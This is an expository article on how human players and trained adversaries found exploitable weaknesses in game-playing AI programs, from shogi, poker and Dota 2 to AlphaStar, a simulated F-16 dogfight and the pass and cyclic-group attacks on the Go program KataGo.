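The organisers replaced the team event with a two-game match between the winner of a new professional tournament and the winner of a computer tournament. Issei Yamamoto's program Ponanza qualified both times. It beat Takayuki Yamasaki 2–0 in 2016. In 2017 it beat Amahiko Satō, who held the Meijin title, one of the two most prestigious in shogi, by the same score. Ponanza won the first game on 1 April, after opening with a gold general move that professionals almost never play, and the second on 20 May.

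Satō played under favourable conditions. Kimura, a fellow professional, said in a talk the following year, *人工知能について思うこと* ("Thoughts on artificial intelligence"), that the organisers had chosen the time limit carefully. Three hours seemed too short for a person and six too tiring, so they settled on five, which Kimura considered enough for a human player to show his full strength. Satō also had a practice copy of the program, and the version he faced was already out of date. Two weeks before the second game, a newer version of Ponanza had lost the world computer championship to elmo.

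Professionals won none of the four games in 2016 and 2017, under the same terms that had helped them win three in 2015. Four games is a small sample, and a player with an even chance in each would lose all four about 6% of the time. The results do show that months of practice against a frozen program were not enough by themselves. The player still had to find a weakness that led to a win, and neither man found one in Ponanza in time.

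### How a program computes near-perfect poker

In Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards and shares up to five face-up cards with the opponent, with four rounds of betting. Because players can't see each other's private cards, a good player has to be unpredictable and bluff with some weak hands, so that a large bet does not always mean a strong hand. The leading poker programs used counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a form of self-play, to calculate how often to bluff.

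Regret here means how much more a player would have won with a different choice. Suppose a player of rock-paper-scissors throws rock and loses a point to paper. Paper would have tied, so the regret for not throwing it is 1. Scissors would have won a point, so its regret is 2. The player adds each regret to a running total for that throw and picks the next throw in proportion to the positive totals, which here means scissors two-thirds of the time and paper one-third. If two copies of this procedure play each other for long enough, each copy's probabilities, averaged over all rounds, approach one-third for every throw.

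CFR does this at every decision point in a poker game, meaning each combination of the player's own cards, the shared cards and the betting so far. On each pass through the game, the program compares the value of each available action with the value of its current mixture. It weights the difference by how likely the deal and the opponent's choices are to lead to that point, assuming that the player had been trying to get there. This assumption is the "counterfactual" in the name. The program then adds the result to the regret totals, adjusts its mixture and makes another pass.

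The method works because low regret means that neither copy could have done noticeably better on average by playing some other fixed strategy throughout. Neither has much to gain from switching, so their strategies form an approximate Nash equilibrium. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, such a strategy has low exploitability, even against an opponent who knows it in full and never makes a mistake.

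The guarantee applies only to average results, so a player can still lose a given hand or a long session through bad luck. The strategy also isn't designed to exploit an opponent's errors; the equal mix in rock-paper-scissors, for example, only breaks even against someone who always throws rock.

### Limit hold'em, essentially solved

The smallest version of poker that people play seriously is two-player limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of each bet and cap the number of raises. It has 3.19 × 10^14 decision points, or 1.38 × 10^13 after merging those that differ only by symmetry, such as a swap of suits. In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015) computed a strategy for the entire game.

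They used a variant called CFR+. In ordinary CFR, an action that does badly early on builds up a large negative total and may need many passes to recover. CFR+ resets negative totals to zero, so an action comes back into use as soon as it proves helpful. The computation ran on 200 computers with 24 processor cores each and took 68.5 days to make 1,579 passes. Limit hold'em is small enough for a computer to calculate the best response to the final strategy exactly. That response wins 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand on average.

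Bowling and colleagues chose their threshold of one thousandth of a big blind per hand by imagining someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years, and always plays the best response to the program's strategy. That comes to about 61 million hands. At 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand, this player's expected profit is about 60,000 big blinds. The result of one hand has a standard deviation of around 5 big blinds, which grows to about 39,000 over 61 million hands. The expected profit is therefore only about one and a half standard deviations, and the player has roughly a 6% chance of ending the 70 years behind. They call the game "essentially" solved because a lifetime of play could not reliably show that the strategy has any weakness.

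This is a much stronger result than a win over a champion because it applies to every possible opponent. No amount of knowledge about the program would help a person against it.

### Claudico loses, 2015

No-limit hold'em, where a player can bet any amount up to all their chips, is far too large for such a computation. Programs for it still worked from a simplified game that grouped similar hands together, and they converted real bets to fit that game.

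Claudico, from Tuomas Sandholm's group at Carnegie Mellon University, was a program of this type. In April and May 2015 it played 80,000 hands at a casino in Pittsburgh against four of the best two-player specialists: Doug Polk, Dong Kim, Bjorn Li and Jason Les. To reduce the effect of luck, the organisers dealt every set of cards twice, so that one professional held the cards Claudico held against another.

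The professionals finished 732,713 chips ahead, or 0.092 big blinds per hand with a big blind of 100 chips. Li won 529,033 chips and Les lost 80,482, so luck may have strongly affected even the ranking of the four players. The players compared notes away from the table and tried bets that the program seemed to handle badly. After converting a bet, Claudico could use the wrong pot size in its calculations, and it sometimes bet enormous sums to win very little.

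The university called the result a statistical tie because it was significant at the 90% level but not at the usual 95%. That was generous, since the professionals finished well ahead. They were probably the better players, but 80,000 hands were not quite enough to establish it.

### Libratus repairs itself, 2017

Sandholm and his student Noam Brown returned to the same casino in January 2017 with a new program, Libratus. It played 120,000 hands over 20 days against Kim, Les, Jimmy Chou and Daniel McAulay, who shared $200,000 according to their results. Brown and Sandholm reported in *Science* that Libratus won 1,766,250 chips, or 0.147 big blinds per hand. Luck alone would produce so large a margin in about two of every 10,000 such matches. All four players lost chips, from about 86,000 for Kim to 880,000 for Les.

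Libratus had three parts. The first was a strategy for a simplified game, which it computed beforehand with a form of CFR and used mainly in the early betting rounds. The second worked during play, solving the rest of the hand afresh in much finer detail from the third round onward. When an opponent bet an unexpected amount, it computed a response to that exact amount, which removed much of the conversion error that had weakened Claudico's play.

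The third part of Libratus repaired gaps in its strategy. In the early betting rounds, the program still rounded unfamiliar bets to a size it knew, which left weaknesses the professionals could look for. Each evening they reviewed the day's hands together and agreed on bet sizes to try the next day. Overnight, a supercomputer identified the bet sizes that the professionals had used most and that were furthest from any in the program's strategy, computed proper responses to about three of them, and added these to the strategy. Chou said that whenever the team found a weakness, it was gone by the following day.

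To make these repairs, Libratus used the professionals' bets only to select which missing parts of its own strategy to fill in, and then computed a near-equilibrium strategy for each part. Learning its opponents' habits instead would have made it exploitable in turn.

Nightly repair especially hurts poker players, because they need so long to confirm that a trick works. The statistical significance of the final result implies that luck moved the average over 120,000 hands by about 40 thousandths of a big blind either way. With that much luck, a trick that gains 100 thousandths per hand needs about 75,000 hands to stand out by two standard errors. The four professionals together played 6,000 hands a day, so they would have needed more than 12 days to confirm such a trick from results alone. They had to judge a weakness by studying individual hands, and could then use it only until the next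 repair. In shogi, Yamaguchi needed a single game to show that his trap worked on AWAKE, and it still worked six weeks later.

Nobody played a comparable match against a frozen Libratus, so the repairs' contribution to the margin is unknown. Libratus started out far stronger than Claudico, and its real-time solving might have been enough to win without the repairs.

### Winning programs with large holes

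Libratus's victory shows that four excellent players could not beat it in 20 days, not that nobody could. Polaris, a University of Alberta program that played limit hold'em, illustrates the difference because exploitability can be calculated in that game. In 2008 it became the first program to beat professionals in a meaningful match. Three years later Michael Johanson and colleagues at the same university computed exact best responses to the strategies it had used. Against its best response, each strategy lost more than 200 thousandths of a big blind per hand, over 200 times as much as the 2015 solution. The professionals had missed these weaknesses, which were worth more per hand than Libratus's winning margin.

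*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced local best response, a simple attack that beat competition programs at no-limit hold'em by wide margins. The attacker starts by treating every hand the program could hold as equally likely. Each time the program acts, the attacker checks how often it would take that action with each possible hand and updates the odds by Bayes' rule. If the program raises with 80% of its strong hands and 10% of its weak ones, a raise makes each strong hand eight times as likely relative to each weak one.

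The attacker then estimates the value of each bet as if nobody would bet again afterwards. For a pot P, an amount c that the attacker must add to stay in, and a further raise a, the value is

U(a) = f·P + (1 − f)·[w·(P + a) − (1 − w)·(c + a)]

where f is the chance that the program folds and w is the attacker's chance of winning if it does not. Suppose the pot is 10, there is nothing to call, and the attacker bets 10. If the program folds 40% of the time and the attacker wins 40% of the remaining hands, the bet is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 10), or 5.2. The attacker makes whichever play has the highest value, and folds if none is above zero.

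Lisý and Bowling tested four programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition. Slumbot and Act1 had come second and third in 2016.

| Program | Loss per hand when the attacker only calls or folds | Loss per hand to the best version of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1.05 big blinds | 5.06 big blinds |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 0.72 | 4.79 |
| Slumbot | 0.52 | 4.02 |
| Act1 | 0.41 | 3.30 |

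All four programs lost more than four times as much to the attack as they would have by folding every hand. Yet less than 0.024 big blinds per hand had separated the top three when they played one another. Slumbot had beaten Act1 head to head but lost more to the attack than Act1 did.

Most of the loss came from grouping hands together. A program that treats two hands as the same has to play them the same way, even when it should fold one of them. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* attributes losses of this kind to bet translation, but the experiments suggest that this was not the main cause. The attack won nearly as much, and slightly more against one program, when it used only bet sizes that the programs already had in their simplified games, so there was nothing to translate.

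Such a test can easily miss a weakness, as another program in the study shows. This program did not group hands, but its simplified game allowed only four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or bet everything. When the attacker was limited to those four actions, it lost about half a big blind per hand, although an exact best response under the same limit would have won 0.09. When the attacker could choose among 56 bet sizes, it won 2.4. The DeepStack team, whose program also computed its responses during play, reported that local best response lost to it by a wide margin. That result rules out the crude weaknesses of the older programs, but a cleverer attack might still have found a weakness.

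Lisý and Bowling did not test Claudico or Libratus, and their attacker, local best response, had an advantage that no professional had. After every action, it could check how the program would have played each of the other hands the program might have held. A person sees one action for one hidden hand and has to guess the rest. The professionals in Pittsburgh were looking for the same kinds of weaknesses with far less information, and they had only until the next night's repairs.

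## Champions, crowds and soldiers against learned systems, 2016 to 2020

The weaknesses of the chess and poker programs mostly came from their programmers' choices, such as how far to search, how to score a pawn chain or which bet sizes to include. Someone who understood the design could often guess where to look. From 2016, the leading programs learned largely through self-play. They had no hand-written scoring rule for an opponent to study, and they tended to go wrong in situations that were rare in their training games. Even the developers could not list those situations in advance, so opponents had to find them by trying unusual things. That takes many games, and the champions who played these programs in public usually got only a few.

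### Lee Sedol's win over AlphaGo

DeepMind trained AlphaGo's network on about 30 million moves by strong amateurs, then had it play millions of games against versions of itself. In March 2016 in Seoul, the program played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles. Lee had no copy of the program to practice against. He could study AlphaGo's five wins over Fan Hui, the European champion, from the previous October, but the program had improved since then. Lee lost the first three games.

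In game four Lee repeated the first 11 moves of game two. He then took territory along the edges and let AlphaGo build up the centre, so that the result would depend on whether he could break into it. AlphaGo excelled at winning through many small gains, and this plan left little room for them. The plan seemed to be failing until move 78, when Lee wedged a white stone between black ones in the centre. AlphaGo's reply was a mistake, but the program still estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and that estimate fell sharply only at move 87.

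Like KataGo, AlphaGo searched mainly the moves its network rated likely, and DeepMind later said that the network had given Lee's move about a 1 in 10,000 chance. A search that divided 100,000 visits strictly according to such probabilities would examine the move ten times. That low probability explains why AlphaGo had not prepared for the move, but not why it answered badly after Lee played it. The 70% estimate means that it also misjudged the fight that followed. David Ormerod, who analysed the match for the website Go Game Guru, thought the search had discarded the critical line of play.

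Between moves 87 and 101 AlphaGo played a series of very bad moves. It chose moves by their chance of winning and ignored the margin, so once every line looked lost, its method did not favor moves that kept the score close. Later analyses suggest that an accurate reply to Lee's move 78 would have kept AlphaGo ahead, so the move worked because this particular program could not handle it.

No professional beat AlphaGo again. In game five the program made a serious early mistake but recovered to win. A stronger version won 60 fast online games against professionals around New Year 2017, and in May AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, 3–0. With a 5% chance of winning each of those 63 games, the professionals would have lost all of them only about 4% of the time, so their real chance was probably lower.

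Those results do not show whether the program still had a weakness like the one Lee found. After game five, nobody got another chance to play the version he had beaten. DeepMind also never released AlphaGo, so outsiders could not play it thousands of times or train another program to attack it, as researchers later did with KataGo.

### A bot that lost to stranger players

The public got to play against OpenAI's bot for the video game Dota 2, a chance that ordinary Go players never had with AlphaGo. The bot played the one-on-one form of the game, in which each player controls a hero supported by towers and a steady stream of weak computer-controlled fighters called creeps. A player wins by killing the other hero twice or destroying a tower. OpenAI trained the bot through self-play and tested it on professionals in August 2017, around the game's annual world championship, The International.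 OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) lists the results. Ratings are in thousands of points, and 99.99% of players are below 7.5.

| Date | Player | Player's rating | Bot's wins and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Blitz | 6.2 | 3–0 |
| 7 August | Pajkatt | 8.5 | 2–1 |
| 7 August | CC&C | 8.9 | 3–0 |
| 9 August | Arteezy | 10 | 10–0 |
| 10 August | Sumail | 8.3 | 6–0 |
| 10 August | Sumail, against the previous day's bot | 8.3 | 1–2 |
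| 11 August | Dendi | 7.3 | 2–0 |

Pajkatt won his game by buying a magic wand early. A wand gains charges when an enemy uses abilities nearby, and its owner can use the charges to heal. The bot usually predicted correctly who would win a fight, but it had never faced an early wand, and Pajkatt lured it into a fight it misjudged. OpenAI then added the purchase to the options the bot used in training. By Thursday, three days later, Sumail noticed that the bot was casting spells from where he could not see it, which stops an opponent's wand from gaining charges, a rule the developers had not known about.

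Sumail's results suggest that the bot changed a lot from day to day. He lost all six games against the newest version and called it unbeatable, but won two of three against the previous day's version. These samples are tiny, but a professional who had figured out one version would have faced a different one the next day.

OpenAI then let people at the championship try to beat the bot by any means they liked. They played more than 1,000 games and found three methods that worked:

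- A player could draw newly arrived creeps away from the bot's side of the map, over and over, until dozens were chasing the player around. The bot's tower eventually fell because it had lost its support.
- Two cheap items made a player's hero much faster than the bot's at the start, enough for an early kill. The player then had to use that lead to get a second kill.
- A player could kill the bot at the start by landing three to five spells in quick succession. This took real skill, and several players rated between 6 and 7 managed it.

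OpenAI gives no success rates, so it is unclear how reliable each method was. But the players who landed the spells were rated below most of the professionals the bot had beaten, and the creep trick took more knowledge of the bot than skill at Dota. The bot trained against copies of itself, which had little reason to lead creeps around the map, so it had probably had little practice against the trick. OpenAI thought it could fix all three weaknesses in much the same way as Pajkatt's wand.

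### OpenAI Five and its 42 defeats

The full game of Dota 2 has five players on each side, and a team wins by destroying a building called the Ancient in the other team's base. OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program for this version, controlled each hero with a copy of the same neural network. It lost to two professional teams, paiN Gaming and Big God, at The International in 2018. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. OpenAI (2019) attributes the improvement mainly to training with eight times as much computation.

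In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) tried to give the program varied experience. It played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones, and the developers randomised the heroes and the items they bought. The match rules still helped the program. It could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and the developers excluded several items that let a player control more than one unit. It also received all the visible information at once, whereas a person has to move the view around the map and click on things to find it.

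Two wins over OG were weak evidence that the program was the better side, since a team with an even chance in each game would lose both a quarter of the time. They were even weaker evidence that it could not be exploited. OpenAI had expected its one-on-one bot to be exploitable and did not know whether Five was too, so from 18 to 21 April it opened Five to anyone who wanted to play, in an event called Arena.

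In the competitive games, 3,193 teams played the program 7,257 times. It won 7,215 games, or 99.4%. Twenty-nine teams, fewer than one in a hundred, beat it, winning 42 games between them. Berner and colleagues counted 3,140 abandoned games as wins for the program, because people often quit when they were losing, sometimes before the fighting had started. Without those games, its win rate falls to 99.0%.

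A few teams did far better than the rest. One won ten games in a row, and the other 28 successful teams won 32 between them. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that three other teams each won three in a row, but that would leave only 23 wins for the remaining 25 teams. The totals fit if the ten-win team was one of the three, in which case two teams won three games each and 26 won once.

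Luck can explain many of the single wins, but not the streak of ten. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes how that team played. Its players spread out, attacked buildings and avoided large fights with the program. They intercepted the program's creeps before these reached their base, which preserved a protection that made their buildings harder to destroy. They also used invisibility, which the program handled badly, to attack a building and escape. Once the Ancient was exposed, the program was slow to defend it, and the players had bought items that did extra damage to buildings.

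This plan was well suited to the opponent. Berner and colleagues write that the program relied heavily on large group battles, and that earlier in its training it had fallen far behind when the other team avoided them. The final version had learned to gather resources when it was behind, but evidently not how to counter a team that kept refusing to fight. Self-play may not have helped much, because the program practiced against versions of itself, which probably also relied on group battles.

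OpenAI had also switched off the program's learning for the event. Teams repeated whatever had worked, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*. Players shared their findings on Reddit and Discord. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, thought further training could fix the trouble with invisibility, but not the weaknesses in the hand-scripted parts of the program, such as the order in which heroes bought items.

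The first defeat came only after 459 games, more than six hours into the event, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. The winner was Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand. In all, 115 players were on a winning side. Their average rating was 6,500, and nearly two-thirds of them were in Immortal, the top tier. The crowd's success therefore came from skill as well as numbers, and the most successful players also had a plan for this particular opponent.

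The size of the crowd still mattered. Only 29 of the 3,193 teams ever won, so OpenAI would have had to invite about 76 teams at random for an even chance that at least one would win a game. Few would have been as strong as OG, but together they would have tried many more approaches than OG could in two games. Teams that share their discoveries can also build on each other's work, as some entrants could in later public contests against AI agents.

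Brockman said the community had not found the kind of easy exploits that work against hand-programmed bots. The limited figures support him, but the average team played only 2.3 games, too few to learn much about the program, and Arena lasted just over three days. In that time, one skilled team still found an exploit it could repeat ten times.

### AlphaStar and the exploiters

DeepMind's StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, first played professionals in December 2018. StarCraft is a real-time war game in which players gather resources, build an army and have to send units out to see what the opponent is doing. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the program beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0 and then, after another week of training, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0. TLO played as Protoss, one of the game's three races, although he normally specialised in another. MaNa was among the ten strongest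 Protoss players.

DeepMind had trained a population of agents and used a different one for each of the ten games, so each man faced five different opponents. One agent favoured an army of Disruptors, for example, and another massed Stalkers, a more mobile unit. If MaNa found a weakness in one agent, he could not test it in the next game. He said afterwards that the match had made him realise how much he normally relied on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions.

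MaNa beat AlphaStar in a live exhibition game in January 2019. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, a report on the StarCraft site TL.net, credits his careful scouting and a strong force of Immortals, a heavy unit that does well against Stalkers. Several times, he also flew a transport carrying a few units to the edge of AlphaStar's base. Each time, AlphaStar brought its army home, the transport picked up the units and left, and the army set out again. This kept the program from attacking while MaNa built a better army.

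Unlike the ten earlier agents, which received data on every visible unit at once, the exhibition agent had to move a camera around the map as a person does. It had also trained for only seven days. DeepMind estimated that the camera made little difference, because on its internal leaderboard the agent was almost as strong as a similarly trained one without the restriction. But the leaderboard measured results against other programs, so it could not show whether the camera made the agent easier to distract with a transport. MaNa had also already played five games against related agents, and one win is not enough to tell which of these factors explains the result.

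DeepMind took the problem of exploits seriously in AlphaStar's training. With simple self-play, a program can go round in circles, learning to beat its latest version while forgetting how to beat an older one. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe a league with three kinds of agent:

- Main agents are the ones DeepMind wanted to make strong. They play some games against themselves and others against past members of the league, and meet an opponent more often the more it beats them. If three old versions win 60%, 30% and 10% of games against a main agent, it meets them in the ratio 6:3:1.
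- Main exploiters play only against the current main agents. Their purpose is to find a way to beat those agents, even if it would fail against anyone else.
- League exploiters play against all past members and look for weaknesses that the whole league shares.

When an exploiter found a strategy that worked, a copy of it joined the league and the main agents practised against it. DeepMind periodically reset the exploiters to a network trained only to imitate people, so that they would look for new strategies. The final league had three main agents, three main exploiters and six league exploiters. It ran for 44 days and produced almost 900 versions of these agents.

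Smaller experiments suggest that this helped. A league with only main agents reached an Elo rating of 1540 against a set of test opponents, and adding both kinds of exploiter raised it to 1824. That gap gives the higher-rated side an expected score of about 84%. Here too, Elo ratings failed to reveal a weakness. Simple self-play reached 1519, close to the 1540 of the best method of choosing opponents, but its win rate against its most difficult past version averaged only 46%, compared with about 70% for the other three methods.

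By October the program also played under tighter limits. DeepMind (2019) announced that AlphaStar now saw the map through a camera, acted less often and could play all three races. It reached Grandmaster, the top league on the game's official servers, and ranked above 99.8% of rated players. It played those games under anonymous accounts, against opponents the matchmaking system chose. Vinyals and colleagues say that these conditions did not directly measure how well people could exploit the program by playing it repeatedly. Arena had tested that for OpenAI Five. AlphaStar's exploiters also played against it to find weaknesses during training, but they could find only those that their own learning method reached, and people might look for others.

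### Five dogfights and a cardboard box

In August 2020 the US military's research agency, DARPA, held the final of AlphaDogfight, a contest between companies' programs for flying simulated F-16s. The winning program, from the contractor Heron Systems, then flew against an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger. DARPA (2020) reported that the program won all five simulated dogfights.

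The score probably understates how one-sided the conditions were. The program had perfect information about the position and movement of Banger's aircraft, which no pilot or real sensor would have. Both sides could use only guns, so the fights left out missiles and most of what happens before aircraft get close. *AI Versus Ace*, a newsletter account, says that Heron's program had flown 4 billion dogfights in training, equal to about 12 years of experience. Twelve years contain fewer than 400 million seconds, so the 4 billion must be a count of something much shorter than a fight, perhaps individual simulation steps.

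A pilot with an even chance of winning each fight would lose five in a row about 3% of the time, so the result is reasonable evidence that the program was better at this narrow task. It is much weaker evidence about whether pilots could learn to beat it. The rules kept the programs from learning during the tournament, which in principle gave Banger a fixed opponent to study, but he had only five fights to do so. Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020) reports that DARPA officials thought AI was still far from ready to take over from pilots in combat. Johns Hopkins APL, which hosted the event, describes its purpose as building trust in autonomous systems; a search for ways to defeat them would have needed many pilots and many more fights.

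Later tests have not supplied that evidence. In September 2023 an AI program flew a converted F-16, the X-62A, in close-range mock combat against an F-16 with a human pilot. The officials who announced the flights the following April declined to say who had won. They said the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of software over 21 test flights, so the program was not a fixed opponent. A 2021 report in China's state-run Global Times is more relevant, though it gives no win rates and nobody outside the military could check it. It quotes a fighter pilot, Fang Guoyu, who at first found an AI opponent easy to beat in a simulator. The program learned from those fights and later beat him with a tactic he had used against it. If the account is accurate, Fang lost his advantage for the same reason Pajkatt had in Dota.

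People on foot had an easier time against a different military system, sensors that DARPA was developing under its Squad X program to warn soldiers when someone approached. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military AI, describes one test in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers spent about a week training a detector to recognise Marines, then put it in the open and challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected. Some used approaches that a person would easily have spotted. WashU's *The AI battlefield* (2023) retells how two somersaulted for 300 yards and two crept up under a cardboard box, giggling audibly. HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* quotes the book's account of another who walked up disguised as a fir tree.

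Scharre heard about the test from Phil Root, a senior DARPA official, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. The story is therefore second-hand, and it doesn't include the number of attempts, the false-alarm rate or a technical description of the detector. It suggests only that a detector trained mostly on people walking can miss people who move or look different. It doesn't show how well a more mature system would do, or whether the same tricks would have worked after the engineers added somersaults and boxes to the training data.

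Still, Banger had to beat his opponent at the task it had trained for, in five fights under fixed rules, whereas the Marines could cross the ground any way they chose. They had presumably seen during the week of training how the people in the examples moved, and they needed no knowledge of machine learning to guess that a somersault would look different.

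## An amateur beats the strongest Go programs, 2022 to 2023

David Wu released KataGo in 2019, and by 2022 it was the strongest Go program open to the public. Amateurs and professionals used it for practice and analysis. Anyone could download it and test it at length, which outsiders could never do with AlphaGo. Wang and colleagues trained another program solely to beat KataGo. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, then learned the winning method from that program's games and used it himself.

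### The rules that matter

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is alive, because the opponent can't fill both at once. A group that can't avoid capture is dead, even while its stones are still on the board.

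A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player then scores one point for each of their stones on the board and for each empty point that only their stones surround. White gets a bonus, 6.5 points in these experiments, for moving second. Human players usually agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. The Tromp–Taylor rules, which computer programs often use, skip this step so that a machine can score the game. If a dead black stone remains in an empty area that White surrounds, White scores nothing for the empty points there.

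### How the attacker learned

KataGo's network proposes moves and estimates who will win, and its search uses both outputs to decide which line to examine next. At each of KataGo's own turns in the tree, the search follows the move with the highest value of

V + α·P·√N / (1 + n)

where V is the average estimate for the positions examined after that move, P is the probability the network gave the move, N is the number of positions examined so far from this point, n is the number examined after that move, and α is a constant. Suppose α is 1 and N is 100. A move with a probability of 60%, 80 examined positions and an average of 0.70 scores about 0.77. A move with a probability of 10% that the search has examined once, with an estimate of 0.50, scores 1.00, so the search looks at it next. The bonus for neglected moves shrinks as n grows, and KataGo usually ends up playing the move it has examined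 most.

This method's weakness is that V comes from the network. If the network misjudges some type of position, the search averages the same mistake over many positions. It corrects the mistake only if some line runs far enough to reach a position the network judges correctly.

Wang and colleagues gave their attacker a smaller network of the same kind as KataGo's, with random starting weights. It trained by playing against frozen copies of KataGo instead of against itself. It learned only from its own turns, because learning from KataGo's turns too would have taught it to imitate KataGo. When it looked ahead, it chose its own moves much as KataGo does. To predict KataGo's replies, it ran KataGo's network and drew a move from the probabilities. This method models KataGo exactly when KataGo plays without search, but underestimates its strength when it searches. The researchers also tried running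 KataGo's full search for every simulated reply, but that multiplies the attacker's computation by the number of visits in KataGo's search.

A beginner that plays only a top program loses every game and learns little. The researchers therefore used a curriculum, a series of opponents of increasing strength. KataGo's project publishes networks from every stage of its training, so the final attacker began by playing against an early, weak one. Once it won more than half its games, it moved on to a later network. After 11 networks it had reached the strongest, which was still playing without search. It then faced that network at 17 levels of search, from 2 visits to 131,072, and had to win three-quarters of its games at nearly every level before moving on.

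The whole process took about a million games, compared with 57 million for KataGo, and used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. The computation figure for KataGo is a minimum, so the true share is probably a little lower. An earlier version that had used only 7.6% as much computation won 94% of its games against KataGo playing with 4,096 visits.

### The pass attack

The team's first attacker took much less computation to train, 0.13% of the amount used for KataGo. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes how it won. The attacker secures one corner and scatters weak stones over the rest of the board, which KataGo surrounds. KataGo could easily capture most of those stones, but it passes before doing so. The attacker passes too, which ends the game. Under Tromp–Taylor rules, the attacker gets its corner, while KataGo gets nothing for the empty points in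 areas that still contain the attacker's stones.

This attacker won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search, which Wang and colleagues estimate plays like a weak professional. In a separate sample of 250 games, KataGo's network predicted after its last move that it would win by about 135 points on average, when it was one move from losing by 86.

Some Go players were unimpressed. In the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS* (2022), one wrote that the researchers had beaten the server or the ruleset rather than KataGo. Another wanted to see a "true" attack but doubted that one was possible. On LessWrong, a commenter in *Adversarial policies beat professional level go ais* argued that KataGo had behaved as its human users would want by ending a game it had won under human rules.

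One of the researchers replied there that KataGo had trained under a range of scoring rules, including the ones in the experiment, and receives the current rules as an input. The researchers had also switched off the options that make it pass early to please human opponents. This answers the objection that KataGo was tested under rules it hadn't trained on. But another commenter pointed out that such positions may be so rare in training that the network had little chance to learn about them, and that a small amount of search solves the problem.

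Later tests support this second objection. The first abstract claimed a win rate above 80% against KataGo with 64 visits. When Wang and colleagues repeated the tests with settings closer to those of real matches, the attacker won 15% of its games at 8 visits and could not exploit KataGo at 32 or more. The network's flaw was real but hardly mattered in normal use.

### The cyclic attack

To rule out such wins, the researchers modified KataGo so that it could pass only when it had no legal moves left outside completely secure territory. The modified version was about as strong as the original, winning 46% of their games, and the pass attacker lost to it 1,000 times in a row. The researchers then trained a new attacker against the modified version, and by the end of November 2022 they had a second method, which involved no scoring technicality.

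The new attacker builds a small group in an area that KataGo controls. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones link up into a ring. The attacker slowly surrounds the ring from outside, fills its liberties and captures it. KataGo loses so many stones at once that it can't recover.

Pelrine annotated a typical game in *Game analysis*. The attacker opened so badly that KataGo's estimate of its own chances passed 90% within nine moves. On move 20 the attacker began a small group that any strong player would call dead, and on move 74 it started using those stones in an encirclement. KataGo had more than 100 moves to react, and until move 189 it could have saved its ring with a simple move that a player with only a few months' experience might have found. It played elsewhere and lost by 83.5 points.

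The attack worked even when KataGo searched far more than usual. The attacker itself used only 600 visits.

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

These results are for ordinary KataGo, without the restriction on passing. With only 50 games, the last two figures are rough. The 95% confidence interval for the 72% win rate runs from about 58% to 84%, so the attacker would probably still win most games. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo becomes stronger than the best human players at around 128 visits. At ten million visits, each move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer.

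Search did help, as the falling win rates show. Pelrine picked ten positions in which KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had made its decisive mistake. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of them. But an attacker trained against more search set traps that took more moves to play out. In 25 games that it won against KataGo with ten million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after the decisive mistake. The average was 6.4 in games that an earlier attacker won against KataGo with 1,600 visits. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits to search its last chance to win in each of five games it had lost with a million visits, and it chose a losing move in all five.

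### Why rings of stones cause errors

Wu thinks the trouble comes from how the network counts liberties. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer combines information only from neighbouring points on the board. To count the liberties of a long group, the network has to pass a running total from stone to stone over many layers, adding each stone's liberties along the way. In a line of stones, the count stops at the end, but in a ring the total can come back to where it started, and the network may count the same liberties again. A ring with six liberties left might then look as if it had 12 or 18, and seem safe when it is close to capture.

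Training does little to teach the network a better method, because large rings in danger are rare. Wu guessed that they appear naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand, and that Go news usually covers a notable case in professional play.

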